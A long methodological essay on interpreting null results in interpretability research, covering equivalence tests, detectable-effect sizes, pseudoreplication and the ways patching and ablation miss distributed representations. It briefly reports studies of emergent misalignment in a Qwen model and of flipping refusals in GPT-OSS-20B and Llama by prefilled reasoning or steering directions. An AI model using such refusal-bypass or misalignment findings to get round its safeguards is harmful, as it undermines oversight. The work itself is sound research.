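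Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a positive control to support a null result on a different question. He altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. To show that his procedure could detect the ability, he fine-tuned a copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 400 altered and 400 unaltered runs, and tested it on 100 new alterations. It identified all 100 and raised no false alarms in 100 unaltered runs. In the original model, a linear probe on the same activations detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained the information that the model failed to report.

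Ferrara's control was a fine-tuned model whose ability was far stronger than anything he was looking for in the others. It shows that his procedure detects near-perfect reporting, but gives little evidence about whether it would detect a model that noticed one alteration in fifty. Detecting such a weak ability depends mainly on the number of trials. Sensitivity rises with the strength of the representation, so a single strong control measures sensitivity at only one strength. Reblitz-Richardson recommends using controls of several strengths. For task representations, the weaker controls could be scaled-down copies of a vector that works at full strength.

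*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tested its insertion procedure by inserting the receiving model's own activations. The model scored 8.84% on 396 samples, the same as with no insertion, so the procedure did no damage. This does not establish that the procedure would transfer useful information if there were any. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), steering at the final token of layer 18 did not change a Gemma model's behaviour. The paper leaves open whether the failure is specific to that site, and treats its positive control as provisional until a rerun with a corrected prompt.

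### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

The second premise, that the method found nothing, often rests on a difference that was not statistically significant. A difference is conventionally significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and the other assumptions of the analysis held. A large p-value may mean that the effect is tiny, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

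Suppose three studies take a vector built from instructions, add it to another kind of prompt, and measure the gain in accuracy over a control vector. The numbers are invented.

| Study | Gain (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | −1.8 to 17.8 | no |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | no |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 | yes |

Studies B and C both rule out a gain above 3 points, while the data in study A are compatible with a gain of 17 points, which would indicate a substantial shared representation. B and C therefore belong together for anyone who wants to know whether an important effect is absent. The usual criterion instead groups A with B as finding nothing and counts C as finding an effect.

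Finding a significant effect in one case but not in another also doesn't show that the effects differ. Suppose a vector raises accuracy by 10 points after demonstrations and by 6 points after an instruction, each with a standard error of 4. The first gain is significant, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the second, at 1.5, is not. But the gains differ by only 4 points, and if the two measurements are independent, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$, so the results are not evidence that the vector's effect depends on the type of prompt.

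Reblitz-Richardson reports making this kind of error in his own project. An early headline claim, from a sample of 11, relied on one patch having a detectable effect and another having no detectable effect. With a sample of 23 and the comparison expressed as a ratio of the two effects, the difference was one of degree.

### Equivalence tests

To show that an effect is too small to matter, a researcher first has to say how large it would need to be to matter, a threshold statisticians call the smallest effect size of interest. Todd and colleagues' function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations by 52 points. A researcher looking for a vector that works for several kinds of prompt might decide that a gain of less than a tenth of that, about 5 points, is negligible. Others may reasonably prefer a stricter margin, which is a reason to publish the interval as well as the conclusion.

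The equivalence test then reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary test assumes that there is no effect and asks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test assumes that there is an effect at least as large as the margin $\Delta$. It has two null hypotheses about the true effect $\mu$, and the researcher has to reject both:

$$\mu \le -\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu \ge +\Delta$$

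Each is a one-sided test, so the procedure is called "two one-sided tests", or TOST. With a margin of 5 points, study B's estimate lies (0.5 + 5) / 0.5 = 11 standard errors above the lower limit and (5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 9 below the upper one. Both exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at 5% in large samples, so the effect is negligible by this standard. Study A's estimate lies 2.6 standard errors above the lower limit, but it is also above the upper limit, so A is inconclusive. Study C passes both tests, so its effect is negligible even though it is significantly different from zero.

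The procedure amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows 5% error at one end. For claims about sharing, the upper limit usually matters more, since a vector that lowers accuracy is poor evidence that two prompts share it. In that case, a researcher could run only the upper test.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applied the procedure to a linear probe and a probe with an extra non-linear layer in ten models. The probes were scored by a correlation, and for each model the paper averaged the difference between the two scores over several training runs. The margin was ±0.03, twice a tolerance of 0.015 already in use for comparing layers. The test used one average per model, so the sample size was ten regardless of the number of activations per probe.

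If a researcher picks the margin after seeing the data, passing an equivalence test shows only which effect sizes the data exclude. Study A could pass with a margin of 17 points, but this would not make its effect negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which each of its nulls would pass and calls these margins "exclusion bounds". For one endpoint with 128 observations, the estimate was −0.088 standard deviations and the bound was ±0.174. The bound for a replication with a Mistral model was ±0.427, which the paper considers too wide to support a null, so it classes that result as inconclusive.

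Ferrara also reported the tightest margin that his data supported. He scored the models by AUROC, the probability that an altered run receives a higher detection score than an unaltered one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For an estimate $\hat\theta$ slightly above chance, the tightest margin at a one-sided error of 5% is

$$\hat{\delta} = \hat{\theta} - 0.5 + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

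where SE is the standard error. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, an advantage of 0.07 percentage points. The data ruled out an advantage of 0.11 points at the 5% level and 0.15 points at p < 0.0001, but could not rule out 0.10 points. On a related measure of discrimination, the 95% interval ran from 0.0017 to 0.0062 and excluded zero. An ordinary significance test on these data would have announced that models can introspect.

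### Planning for a null

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would have a good chance, usually 80%, of finding significant. For an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, it is about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Study A's minimum detectable effect is therefore 14 points and study B's is 1.4.

This number links the statistics to the first premise. If the true gain were 10 points, study A's sensitivity would be only about 52%, meaning it would have reached significance about that often. This assumes the researcher chose the right layer, position and kind of vector, and poor choices would lower the sensitivity further. The minimum detectable effect describes the design, so the bound on the true effect has to come from the interval calculated from the actual data. In study A, that interval extends beyond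 14 points.

Searching many components makes an effect in any one of them harder to detect. Testing each of GPT-J's 448 heads at the 5% level would produce about 22 false positives if no head mattered. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which raises the estimate needed for significance from 1.96 to about 3.9 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect for a single head then rises to about 4.7 standard errors, so a corrected search can easily miss a head whose effect would be detectable if that head were tested alone.

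Researchers can often calculate whether an experiment could give a conclusive result before they run it. Reblitz-Richardson considered repeating an inconclusive experiment on Llama with more prompts. From the saved data, he calculated that the interval for the ratio of interest ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and that no feasible number of prompts would narrow it enough, because one of the outcomes was already at its ceiling. He concluded that he should intervene in the opposite direction, where the outcome could still change.

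### Zero successes and independent observations

Studies of task transfer sometimes report that a swap never worked. Suppose that a researcher copies a vector into 50 prompts and the model does the task in none of them. If the true success rate were $p$, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{50}$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

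$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

Zero successes in 50 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5.8%, at one-sided 95% confidence. The rule of three, a quick approximation, divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 6%. The same limitation applies to Ferrara's positive control, where zero errors in 100 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to just under 3%.

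With small samples, the limit is very loose. Reblitz-Richardson took seven requests that GPT-OSS-20B refused and began the model's reasoning with text suggesting the request was acceptable. The model still refused all seven, but the upper limit on the true rate of change is 43% by the rule of three and 35% by the exact formula, so the result is weak evidence that the model's decision was fixed. When he later used a graded series of such openings, the strongest reversed 6 refusals out of 10, and 5 out of 10 on a repeat.

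Near-zero rates also need an upper limit. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched the state at the last word of a prompt to make a model rhyme with a different word, which worked in up to 96% of trials in Gemma 3 27B. Control patches, which used either zeros or a state from another prompt, almost never had this effect. With about 80 control trials per layer, the paper gives an upper limit of 17% on the control rate, which is far below 96% but still well above zero.

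These formulas assume that trials are independent, which is often false. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the error of treating dependent trials as independent, called pseudoreplication, as having "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It recommends finding the level at which the experimental conditions vary independently and counting observations at that level. Fifty queries about capitals that all receive the same vector provide evidence only about that vector and that task. A claim about tasks in general requires testing many tasks, and zero successes in 50 tasks would still allow sharing in up to 5.8% of similar tasks. Two closely related tasks, such as capitalising a word and capitalising its first letter, would count as fewer than two independent tasks.

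The choice of unit weakened a null result in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Nadaf studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that misbehaved on many topics after training on bad advice about one. He asked whether this general misbehaviour could be separated from the model's ability to write as a bad character. He removed what he took to be the separate part and measured whether misbehaviour dropped more than the writing ability. It did not. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. He had set an equivalence margin of ±0.4 in advance, and the study's minimum detectable effect was 0.335, so the result looked like a well-supported null.

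The 195 test items, however, came from only 75 distinct prompts. When Nadaf averaged within each prompt and repeated the analysis, the estimate became −0.30, and both the interval and the minimum detectable effect extended beyond the margin. A change of this size is unsurprising, because if items from the same prompt were perfect copies, the standard error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{195/75} \approx 1.6$, raising a minimum detectable effect of 0.335 to 0.54. Nadaf now describes the result as a failure to reject, with no equivalence bound. The tendency and the ability may be inseparable, or the test may have been too weak to separate them.

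### Bounded absence

A bounded absence, a term Nadaf also uses, is a negative claim that specifies the kind of representation the researcher searched for and the largest effect the data still allow. In the form "no representation of kind K, at sites S, has effect E in all the cases", E is the upper limit of the interval. The sensitivity measurements support the choice of K by showing that the search can find such a representation where one exists.

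Ferrara's result is close to this form, but the tight bound covers less than his headline claim about eight models. The 11,216 pairs come from two models of about 7 billion parameters, while the comparison across all eight has 508 pairs and an interval nearly 20 times as wide. The bound also covers only the models' yes-or-no answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's confidence in its answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about how to score unreadable answers. When Ferrara counted them as reports of no change instead of dropping them, his main estimate of discrimination went from +0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift much larger than the width of its interval.

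A search can't prove that tasks share no representation of any possible kind, but it can support a negative claim that specifies a class of representations and a margin. The same kind of interval can support either the negative or the positive. With a margin of 5 points, an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5 supports the negative, and an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 2 supports the positive. In a Bayesian calculation with a 50% prior, a method with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate gives 95% confidence in existence after a find and 95% confidence in absence after a null result. At 60% sensitivity, the figures are 92% and 70%. Confidence in absence falls further because the method more often misses a representation that exists.

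Positive findings aren't proofs either. Reblitz-Richardson reported that pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activity along a direction associated with harm flipped 23% of its replies between refusing and complying. When he later compared that direction with random ones of the same length, it flipped no replies, while the random ones flipped many.

Showing that no shared representation exists requires ruling out the whole class of candidates, while one good example is enough to show that one does. GPT-J's 448 heads are few enough to test individually, but there are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ways to choose ten of them. Bounds on individual heads don't rule out a large joint effect, because small effects can add up. If a study shows that each of 20 heads contributes less than 2 points, together they could still contribute nearly 40 if the effects simply add, and more if the heads reinforce one another.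 *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* makes the same point about its own bounds, which don't limit how much small changes could add up to over repeated rounds.

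## How localisation methods overlook distributed representations

Localisation keeps the few parts with the largest individual effects. This works well when a handful of heads produce most of the effect and their contributions add up. It works badly for a distributed representation, in which many heads, positions or directions carry the information jointly and each may matter little alone. Localisation can miss these representations for several separate reasons, and a larger sample addresses only some of them.

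### Heads that can replace each other

Suppose a researcher measures a model's preference for "Cairo" over a wrong answer as a difference in logits. The difference is 4 when two particular heads are working and 0 when neither is. When only one is working, the difference depends on how the two heads' effects combine.

| How the heads combine | One head working | Effect of ablating one | Effect of restoring one | Interaction |
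|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Their effects add | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ablating heads only one at a time will therefore miss heads that can replace each other, and restoring them only one at a time will miss heads that must work together. The last column is the first effect minus the second.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this term arises whenever a researcher patches a component of a transformer, because the residual stream always carries information around that component. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output when both the component and the rest of the model have their clean values, $Y_{10}$ the output when only the component does, $Y_{01}$ when only the rest does, and $Y_{00}$ when neither does. Then

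$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{01}}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y_{10} - Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising}} + \underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and its upper bound grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations.

They measured these terms in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on a much-studied task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Name movers are the heads that write the correct name to the output. Denoising one of them, head 9 in layer 9, gave an effect of 2.575, the largest of any head. The interaction was −2.281, so noising it gave only 0.294, which ranked 12th. Four other heads that can supply the name ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

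Denoising missed a different group, nine heads that detect the repetition of "John" and pass this information to later heads. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranked them between 19th and 139th, because restoring one has little effect while the others remain corrupted. The causal indirect effect, the denoising score used to select heads for function vectors, should therefore favour heads that can supply the task on their own and may miss heads that prepare information for them.

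The agreement between the two rankings depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.919. When it used names that did not repeat, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A researcher can run both directions for each head and report the interaction, which doubles the number of patched runs. The interaction shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not which other heads it depends on.

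### Backup heads and self-repair

Some heads do almost nothing until another head is ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined this behaviour in the same GPT-2 circuit. The model normally prefers the right name by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three main name movers lowered this preference only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

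To check that the backups cause the recovery, the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at the outputs they give in the intact model. This caused a further drop of 0.57 logits. Such compensation for damage is called self-repair, and it makes any single ablation underestimate the contribution of the component it removes.

Gong and colleagues also prove that in some networks a dormant backup head and an irrelevant head have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect while the model is intact. No score computed from those quantities can separate the two, however many prompts the researcher uses. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

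This ranking placed a known backup head above another candidate 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model and 60% for ordinary single ablation. The figure fell to about 40% with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage.

The method needs a known set of main heads to remove, and the evidence for it is weaker outside this circuit. In 12 tests on held-out prompts, covering four mechanisms, its scores agreed in direction with a direct measure of repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

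Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who removed heads by patching in activations from another prompt, found that individual backups behaved less uniformly. After they removed the name movers, one head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But for three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02. Patching all 144 heads lowered the preference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by about 4.75. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact and hurt when it is not, so a claim such as "this head carries 10% of the effect" can depend on which other heads are patched.

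A search for a shared task representation could use the two-stage design. A researcher would ablate the top heads for demonstrations, then rank the remaining heads again. If the heads that normally respond to instructions now ranked highest, that would be evidence of an overlap that is hidden in the intact model.

### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Even without self-repair, patching and ablation can disagree about the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network that chooses between two answers according to the sign of

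$$s(x) = c(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x)$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly part $i$ writes its fixed direction on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is how much the decision responds to that direction, and $c(x)$ is everything else. The proof assumes that the parts' contributions simply add, that deleting one part leaves the others and $c(x)$ unchanged, and that the decision is a linear function of the result. Copying part $i$ from a donor prompt $x_A$ into a receiver prompt $x_B$, and deleting part $i$ on $x_B$, then change $s(x_B)$ by

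$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)], \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\, \alpha_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how its activation differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its activation on the receiving prompt. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Khemais's example of the mismatch works for two or more parts. With three, each part writes −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor, every $\beta_i$ is 1, and $c$ is 0.5 on both prompts. The receiver's score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and the donor's is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, so their decisions are opposite. Patching any one part adds 1.5 to the receiver's score, giving 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating any one part adds only 0.5, giving −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Ablating all three gives 0.5 and flips it. A researcher would therefore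 judge every part decisive from patching alone, but dispensable from single ablations alone.

The opposite disagreement follows from the same formulas. If a part writes −2 on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but deleting it would raise the score from −1 to 1. Patching therefore cannot detect a signal that is the same in both runs, which matters most when a researcher is looking for something common to all tasks.

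Khemais checked the prediction on small transformers trained to look up values by key under two prompt formats. In one of them, patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights that produce this output left 57% of answers correct. The simplified model assumes that the other parts stay unchanged, which is false in real networks because an MLP reads the output of the heads before it. Over 39 combinations of ablated parts, the model's predictions grew less accurate as this interaction increased (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cutoff that seemed to separate good predictions from bad in the first 14 combinations failed on the others.

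The two tests measure different things, so researchers can learn from differences in their results. *Beyond Importance* (Guo and Du, 2026) compares replacing a component's activation with setting it to zero, to separate components that carry relevant content from those whose removal merely disrupts the computation. On factual recall in GPT-2 small and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this comparison identified an early-layer channel that standard importance scores underestimate.

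### Keeping only the top few

Suppose that 200 of GPT-J's 448 heads each add 0.005 to the probability of the right answer, together raising it from 0 to 1. The top 20 heads would then account for only 10% of the increase, even if the ranking were perfect.

A real ranking would be much worse. If a head's measured effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 25 prompts give a standard error of 0.1 / √25 = 0.02, four times the true effect. With independent and normally distributed errors, about 12 of the top 20 heads would be among the 200 that matter, compared with about 9 if the 20 were drawn at random. The selected heads would also all have measured effects of roughly 0.036 or more, at least seven times the true value, because the ranking favours heads whose errors happen to be positive. Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, 450 in all,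 which in this example would reduce the standard error to about 0.005, still as large as the effect.

Reducing the error to half the effect would take 1,600 prompts per head. Patching heads in groups takes fewer prompts. A random group of 50 would include about 22 heads that matter, with a joint effect of 0.11 if their effects add. If the spread between prompts stays at 0.1, 25 prompts would put this effect more than five standard errors above zero. Plotting the joint effect against the number of heads would also show whether it levels off or keeps rising.

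The levelling-off at about ten heads in GPT-J is good evidence of a concentrated component. But Todd and colleagues' vector restored only 57.5% of the model's ability when the prompt had no demonstrations, and some of the remaining ability may depend on heads whose effects are too small to rank.

Another check is to compare the top heads with random heads of the same kind. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer depends on what caused the answer. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to explain their choice.

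In a preliminary test with another kind of cue, on 35 items, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, compared with about 32% for a random set matched by layer and type, a ratio of 2.85. In the run that produced the explanation, the ratio was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 times its spread, both below the required 2. Eftekharizadeh notes that a ratio near 1 could mean either that the mechanism is diffuse or that the measurement is too coarse to find a concentrated one. Without a check on the strength of the measurement, neither interpretation has support.

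### Averaging over prompts

The averaging that strips the particular countries out of a function vector also strips out a task code that depends on context.

Suppose a head marks the capitals task by writing (2, 0) when the prompt uses arrows and (−2, 0) when it uses colons, and later layers interpret this output according to the layout. Over an equal mix of layouts, the average output is (0, 0). Adding this average to a new prompt has no effect, even though the head specified the task in every prompt. Averaging the outputs separately for each layout would give two vectors that each work for their own layout.

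Averaging codes that are at right angles, or nearly so, weakens them without erasing them. The vectors for different question types in *Causality ≠ Invariance* are nearly at right angles. For example, the average of (3, 0) and (0, 3) is (1.5, 1.5), which contains each code at half strength. If 100 prompts had 100 unrelated codes of equal length, the average would be about a tenth as long as each.

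One diagnostic is to compare the length of the average with the average length. If $\mathbf{a}_p$ is the head's output on prompt $p$, then

$$r = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \mathbf{a}_p \right\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_p \lVert \mathbf{a}_p \rVert}$$

is 1 when the head writes the same vector every time. It is 0 in the example with arrows and colons, and 0.71 in the example with right angles. A low value doesn't prove that the average has lost a task code, because the particular countries also lower it. The researcher has to follow up by copying the head's output from single prompts, within one layout at a time.

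Comparing insertion with mean ablation also helps. In the example with arrows and colons, replacing the head's output with its average erases the code and lowers performance, but adding the same average to a bare prompt has no effect.

Averaging a head's effect over prompts can hide its influence, as averaging outputs can. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half has a mean effect of zero. Reporting the spread of each head's effect as well as its mean would reveal such heads.

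### Searching one position or one layer

A 40-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,280 residual-stream states, one per token after each layer. A search at the last token covers 32 of them. If the task representation is in the other 1,248, or spread over several positions, the search will miss it.

Suppose four tokens each hold a quarter of the task signal, and a later head adds them up and triggers the task when the total exceeds 0.6. Copying the state at any one position gives 0.25, which is too little to trigger the task, but copying three gives 0.75, and the model performs it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports a similar jump, from 0% to 96%, when the researchers intervened at several positions together. Testing only layer 20 could also miss the task, because heads may write it at layer 10 and later layers may overwrite it by layer 15.

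Trying every pair of states would take more than 800,000 tests per prompt. It is easier to start from an intervention that must work and shrink it. Copying the states at every position after one layer transfers the whole prompt, because the later layers receive nothing else. The researcher can then copy each half of the positions separately. If neither half transfers the task, the representation is spread across both, or at least the model needs something from each.

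Copying states between runs position by position requires prompts of equal length. In Eftekharizadeh's study, an early version of such an experiment was invalid because deleting the cue shifted every later token. Replacing the cue with neutral text of the same length fixed the alignment, and the apparent transfer of cue information disappeared. Misaligned positions can therefore create a false finding as well as hide a real one.

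### Fast approximations of patching

Testing 5,120 heads on 100 prompts takes 512,000 patched runs. Many researchers use attribution patching instead, which estimates every head's effect from one backward pass per prompt, the computation that gives the slope of the output with respect to each activation. If patching would change an activation by $\delta$, and $M$ is the output measure, the estimate is the slope times the change:

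$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$$

Attribution patching is accurate if the output changes linearly with the head's contribution. Suppose instead that scaling the contribution from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$ changes the probability of the right answer along the curve $1/(1 + e^{6 - 10a})$, which is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. The true effect of patching is 0.98, but attribution patching uses the slope at $a = 0$ and estimates 0.025, so the head drops out of the ranking.

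Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the response of the network after the patched component. Earlier explanations, which they review, included activations that behave differently on the two inputs, effects that cancel, and the softmax step in attention, which redistributes weight between positions. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the error is

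$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{a remainder that grows with } \lVert\delta\rVert^3$$

The curvature in $H$ was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component alone increased the error to above 750%.

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the term with $H$, which requires one more backward pass. In the example above, it raises the estimate from 0.025 to 0.15, still far from 0.98. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and correcting each one gives an estimate of 1.00. The remainder shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

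Each method's score was its error on the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. On the name task in GPT-2, the error was 18% for attribution patching, 12% with a one-step correction and 3% with five steps. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose activations changed by much larger amounts, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%. On factual recall in Gemma 2 9B, five steps only reduced the error from 61% to 57%.

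One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 helps detect the repeated name. It ranked 7th by true effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. A researcher keeping only the top 20 would have dropped it. The correction moved it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and treating a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. In the Pythia model, this flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The head in layer 4 had a ratio of 1.32.

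All these figures are relative to single-component patching. Even a perfect correction would therefore have the same problems with backups and interactions, because patching several heads at once adds terms for each pair of heads, and the correction leaves these terms out.

### Outcomes too coarse to register a change

Many studies measure whether the model's top answer is right. Suppose that on a bare prompt the model repeats "Egypt", with "Cairo" 3.5 logits behind, and that ten heads each raise "Cairo" by 0.4 logits. If those are the only two candidates, patching one head raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.029 to 0.043. The top answer is still "Egypt", so accuracy does not change in any of the ten single-head tests. Patching all ten heads together raises "Cairo" by 4 logits, to a probability of 0.62, which makes it the top answer.

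One of Eftekharizadeh's tests edited a single direction in each model's internal state, chosen to represent the cue, and compared the explanations the models wrote with and without the edit. The models always chose their most probable next token, so an edit that changed none of those choices left the text identical and scored exactly zero.

| Model | Tests with an effect of exactly zero | Total tests | Share |
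|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,126 | 1,164 | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,975 | 2,988 | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,987 | 2,010 | 98.9% |

A finer measure tracked next-token probabilities just before the explanation began. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shift was 0.28% of the shift produced by changing the cue itself, with an interval that excluded zero. The text comparison could not have detected an effect that small. But the shift was not good evidence that the explanation used the cue, because a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it.

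Eftekharizadeh treats the zeros as a limit of the measure's resolution and bases claims of equivalence only on the finer measure. Eftekharizadeh also rules out strengthening the edit until the text changes, since that amounts to searching for a positive result. For task representations, a logit difference or the log-probability of the right answer will usually show changes that accuracy does not. Accuracy still matters for judging whether the model would behave differently.

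### Readouts limited to words or directions

A researcher who looks for heads whose outputs decode to task names will miss heads that write the task in another form. For example, Hendel and colleagues' vector for capitals in Pythia 12B worked without decoding to any related word. It is safest to test heads by swapping their outputs between prompts, whatever words those outputs decode to.

Searches for a single direction can fail when a variable has more than two values. Suppose a model represents options A, B and C as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The steps from A to B, B to C and C to A are then (−1, 1), (−1, −2) and (2, 1). These add up to zero, so their average gives no direction.

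Eftekharizadeh ran into a version of this problem when a single direction for "the cue changed" did not carry over to held-out items, because the 20 items contained 14 different pairs of options. Fitting one vector per option and taking the differences between these vectors explained 94% to 97% of the variation between paired prompts on new items in three models. Both methods were linear and differed only in how many directions they allowed.

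Linear methods also cannot find some codes. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both mean capitals while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both mean currencies. The two tasks then have the same average and no straight line separates them, although the product of the two numbers is 1 for capitals and −1 for currencies. A non-linear probe would find this, but sufficiently flexible probes also succeed on networks with random weights. A researcher who uses one should therefore also run it on scrambled labels and on an untrained copy of the model.

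### When a concentrated mechanism answers the question

A defender of localisation could reply that researchers often want to know only about concentrated mechanisms. Gong and colleagues distinguish between asking which heads matter in the intact model, which matter after a particular failure, and which become more important because of it. Someone asking the first question, such as which heads a model normally relies on to name capitals, can reasonably leave out a dormant backup.

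The reply also holds for research on control. If adding the sum of ten heads' outputs makes GPT-J name capitals, that vector is useful whether or not 200 other heads carry traces of the same task. A compact mechanism is also easier to describe and check. The researcher should still test the selected heads jointly on new prompts and report how much of the behaviour they restore. If they restore most of it, the search was sufficient for this purpose, even though it ignored the other heads.

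The defence fails when a conclusion depends on the heads that were not selected. For example, deleting the main heads may not remove a capability, because backup heads may restore it. Comparing the main heads also cannot show that two kinds of prompt share nothing. Suppose demonstrations and instructions both act through the same 180 heads, which carry about 90% of the effect in each case, and each also has 20 slightly stronger heads of its own. The two top-20 lists would not overlap, even though most of the effect came from shared heads.

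## Demonstrations and instructions: a negative finding and a shared mechanism found later

Davidson and colleagues based their negative claim largely on the small overlap between the 20 heads with the largest effects under demonstrations and the 20 with the largest effects under instructions. In 2026, another group searched for heads with a different property and found many that both kinds of prompt activate. Both findings can be true if the earlier claim covers only function vectors.

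### Function vectors from instructions

Todd and colleagues' procedure needs two versions of each prompt, one that specifies the task and one that doesn't. Shuffling the outputs in a set of demonstrations produces the second version, but an instruction has no outputs to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability, generated in three ways. They then patched each attention head's average output under real instructions into the uninformative prompts and kept the 20 heads that most raised the probability of the correct answer.

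A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the instructions. It received demonstrations of a task and wrote ten prompts to help a smaller model perform it. The researchers repeated this 20 times per task with a ten-word limit and 20 times without one, then kept the five instructions that gave the model under study its highest accuracy. The demonstrations and instructions may not always have specified the same task. For a task of picking the abstract concept from a list of objects, the generated instructions included "Identify the adverb or adjective in the list", which can have a different answer. Some of the measured difference between demonstrations and instructions could therefore be a difference between tasks.

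The study covered 50 datasets, nearly all from Todd and colleagues' collection, including capitals, antonyms, translation and choosing an item from a list. It left out a few classification tasks because the generated instructions often didn't specify the answer format. The 12 models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the analysis concerns four of them, the base and "Instruct" versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Instruct versions had further training to follow instructions (post-training). The table gives the four models' average accuracy before any intervention.

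| Model | Query alone | Query with instruction | Ten shuffled demonstrations | Ten intact demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 71% | 15% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11% | 83% | 19% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 77% | 20% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 18% | 85% |

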